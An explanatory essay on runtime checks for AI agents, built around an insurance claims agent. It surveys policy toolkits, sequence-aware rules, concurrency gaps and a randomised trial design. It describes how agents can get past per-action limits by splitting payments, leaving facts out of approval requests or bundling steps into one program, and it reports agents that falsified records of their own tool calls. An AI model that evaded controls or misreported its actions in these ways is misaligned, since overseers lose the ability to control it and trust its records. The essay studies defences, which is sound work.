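The wrapper can also limit what the agent can do, whatever its reasons. If the insurer requires a manager's approval for any payment above $3,000, the wrapper will stop the $4,200 payment for the seeping joint without checking the explanation. It will also stop correct payments of that size and let a wrong payment of $650 through. Such a limit caps the damage from one decision but doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

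Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes free, open-source software that intercepts each action before it happens and compares it with the organisation's rules. By Microsoft's own measurement, 99% of these checks take under 0.1 milliseconds.

Microsoft has since added the Agent Control Specification, a common format for such rules. It defines eight points at which a wrapper can run a check, including before and after each call to the model or a tool. Each check returns one of four results: allow, warn, deny or escalate. If the check itself fails, the system blocks the action. The insurer could write its payment limit once and keep using it after moving the agent to different software.

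AgenticRei's rules can impose duities as well as permit or prohibit actions, and it denies any action that no rule permits. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the claims agent. A payments agent may not make a high-value payment alone, but approval from a named treasury authority overrides the ban. An approved payment can then create a duty to file a report with the US authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt.

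This design benefits the insurer partly because it requires a recorded policy change to raise the limit from $3,000 to $10,000. Joshi and colleagues warn that companies often relax such thresholds gradually until nobody can say who authorised the result.

In early tests on one machine, each AgenticRei check took under 10 milliseconds. The software is still a prototype and only simulates part of approval verification. It can track the deadline for the report and alert someone if the agent misses it, but it can't make the agent file the report.

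### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A limit on single actions can fail even when it works as written. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent with a $1,000 limit per transaction that is asked to pay $5,000. The agent makes five transfers of $1,000, and each one passes the check.

The research firm describes five such failures and considers all of them unsolved. The table applies each to the insurer and adds a rule that might catch it.

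| Forrester's example | Version for the insurer | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Five permitted transfers add up to a forbidden payment | Two payments of $2,100 for one leak | Add up all payments on a claim |
| 200 permitted lookups produce a bulk export of customer data | The agent copies 200 claim files into one spreadsheet | Limit the number of files per day |
| Five agents each contact a customer once, against a limit of one contact a day | Five agents ask the same customer for documents | Keep one count per customer for all agents |
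| An agent leaves unfavourable facts out of a request for approval | The agent omits the second page when it asks a manager to approve $4,200 | Send the whole file with every request |
| An agent told to find the cheapest provider picks a faster one that costs 40% more | The agent does the same with a repair firm | Compare its choice with the lowest acceptable quote |

"Unsolved" seems too strong for the first three, because a running total would catch them if someone thought to write the rule. Forrester itself describes a vendor's fix for the split payment, which ties each payment to an invoice number and allows only one per invoice. That rule works without interpreting the agent's plan, but it might block a legitimate final payment after a deposit.

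The last two are harder. A manager who receives the whole file may read only the agent's summary. Comparing quotes works when the goal is the lowest price, but a program can't easily verify a goal such as "treat the customer fairly".

#### Rules that take account of earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules over sequences. Each rule is a function

π(agent, steps so far, proposed action, shared state) → a number from 0 to 1

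where the result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The shared state contains facts about other agents, such as which of them have opened confidential files. An ordinary permission is a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action.

In one example, each piece of data has a sensitivity level. If the claims agent has opened a medical report rated 4 out of 5 and then tries to send an email outside the company, the rule returns 0.8. Either action alone would have been acceptable. The software can store the highest sensitivity level so far, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history at every step.

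The scores from separate rules combine as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

so ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a total of about 0.65. An insurer that keeps adding rules could end up blocking actions that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a mode that only flags problems before letting them block anything.

Their paper contains no experiments. Two of its three authors also work for Kyvvu, a company that sells a system of this type. That system's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has tested them as probabilities. A rule can miss a violation if the agent writes a program and runs it as one step, because the wrapper may not detect what the program does.

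A spending limit can also fail when two agents act at the same moment. If each starts a $2,100 payment on the same claim, both may read a running total of zero, and both payments will be approved even though together they exceed the $3,000 limit. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's shared records can miss violations when many agents run at once. A payment system can prevent this by locking the claim until the first payment has finished, which briefly delays the second.

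Some available tools do not track sequences by themselves. Microsoft's specification evaluates each call separately and considers earlier steps only if the insurer's program passes them in. A program that left out the first payment would get approval for the second. AgenticRei also evaluates one action at a time.

Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan their way around the rules, which in March 2026 they considered reasonable for agents at the time but fragile. The Hugging Face break-in four months later makes that assumption look less reasonable, because METR found that some of the agents involved had falsified records of their own tool calls. Rules over sequences of actions therefore defend well against accidental combinations, but less well against an agent that is looking for a way around them.

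### Testing the checks

The insurer can find out whether any of these checks is worth having by assigning them to claims at random. With a before-and-after comparison, like the one in the Ontario study of surgical checklists, it might mistake the effect of a new model or a mild winter for an effect of the check.

A useful trial would have four groups:

1. The program stores the decision record but runs no checks on it.
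2. The program applies Waxell's default minimums for explanation length, options and confidence, and sends failures to a handler.
3. The program sends the same number of claims to a handler but picks them at random.
4. The program compares cited facts with the database and runs a second system, and sends mismatches and disagreements to a handler.

The third group matters because any rule that sends claims to competent people will reduce errors. Suppose 20% of all claims are wrong, and the minimums in the second group stop 100 claims in 1,000, of which 20 are wrong. If the handlers correct all 20, the error rate falls from 20% to 18%. Reviewing 100 claims picked at random would have about the same effect, because they would also contain about 20 errors. The minimums would therefore have determined only how many claims to review.

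Payment limits and any legally required oversight should stay in place in every group. The insurer should also freeze the agent's program during the trial. If the developer added a standard sentence to the explanations after seeing errors from the second group, the change would affect all four groups.

A handler who doesn't know which group a claim belongs to then decides what the correct outcome was. The main measure is the share of claims with a wrong final outcome. It has to include claims that a check stopped, because otherwise a check would look better merely for removing difficult cases. The insurer should also count wrong payments and wrong denials separately, and record the cost per claim, including reviews, and how long customers waited.

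The insurer needs about 900 claims in each of the two groups it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 25,000 per group to detect a fall from 20% to 19%. Judging 3,600 claims, 900 for each of the four arrangements, would cost $180,000 at $50 each, so a small insurer might start with closed claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. It can run each closed claim under all four arrangements, which allows a more precise comparison than using different claims for each. It still needs a live trial to measure how long customers wait and how well handlers perform on an ordinary working day.
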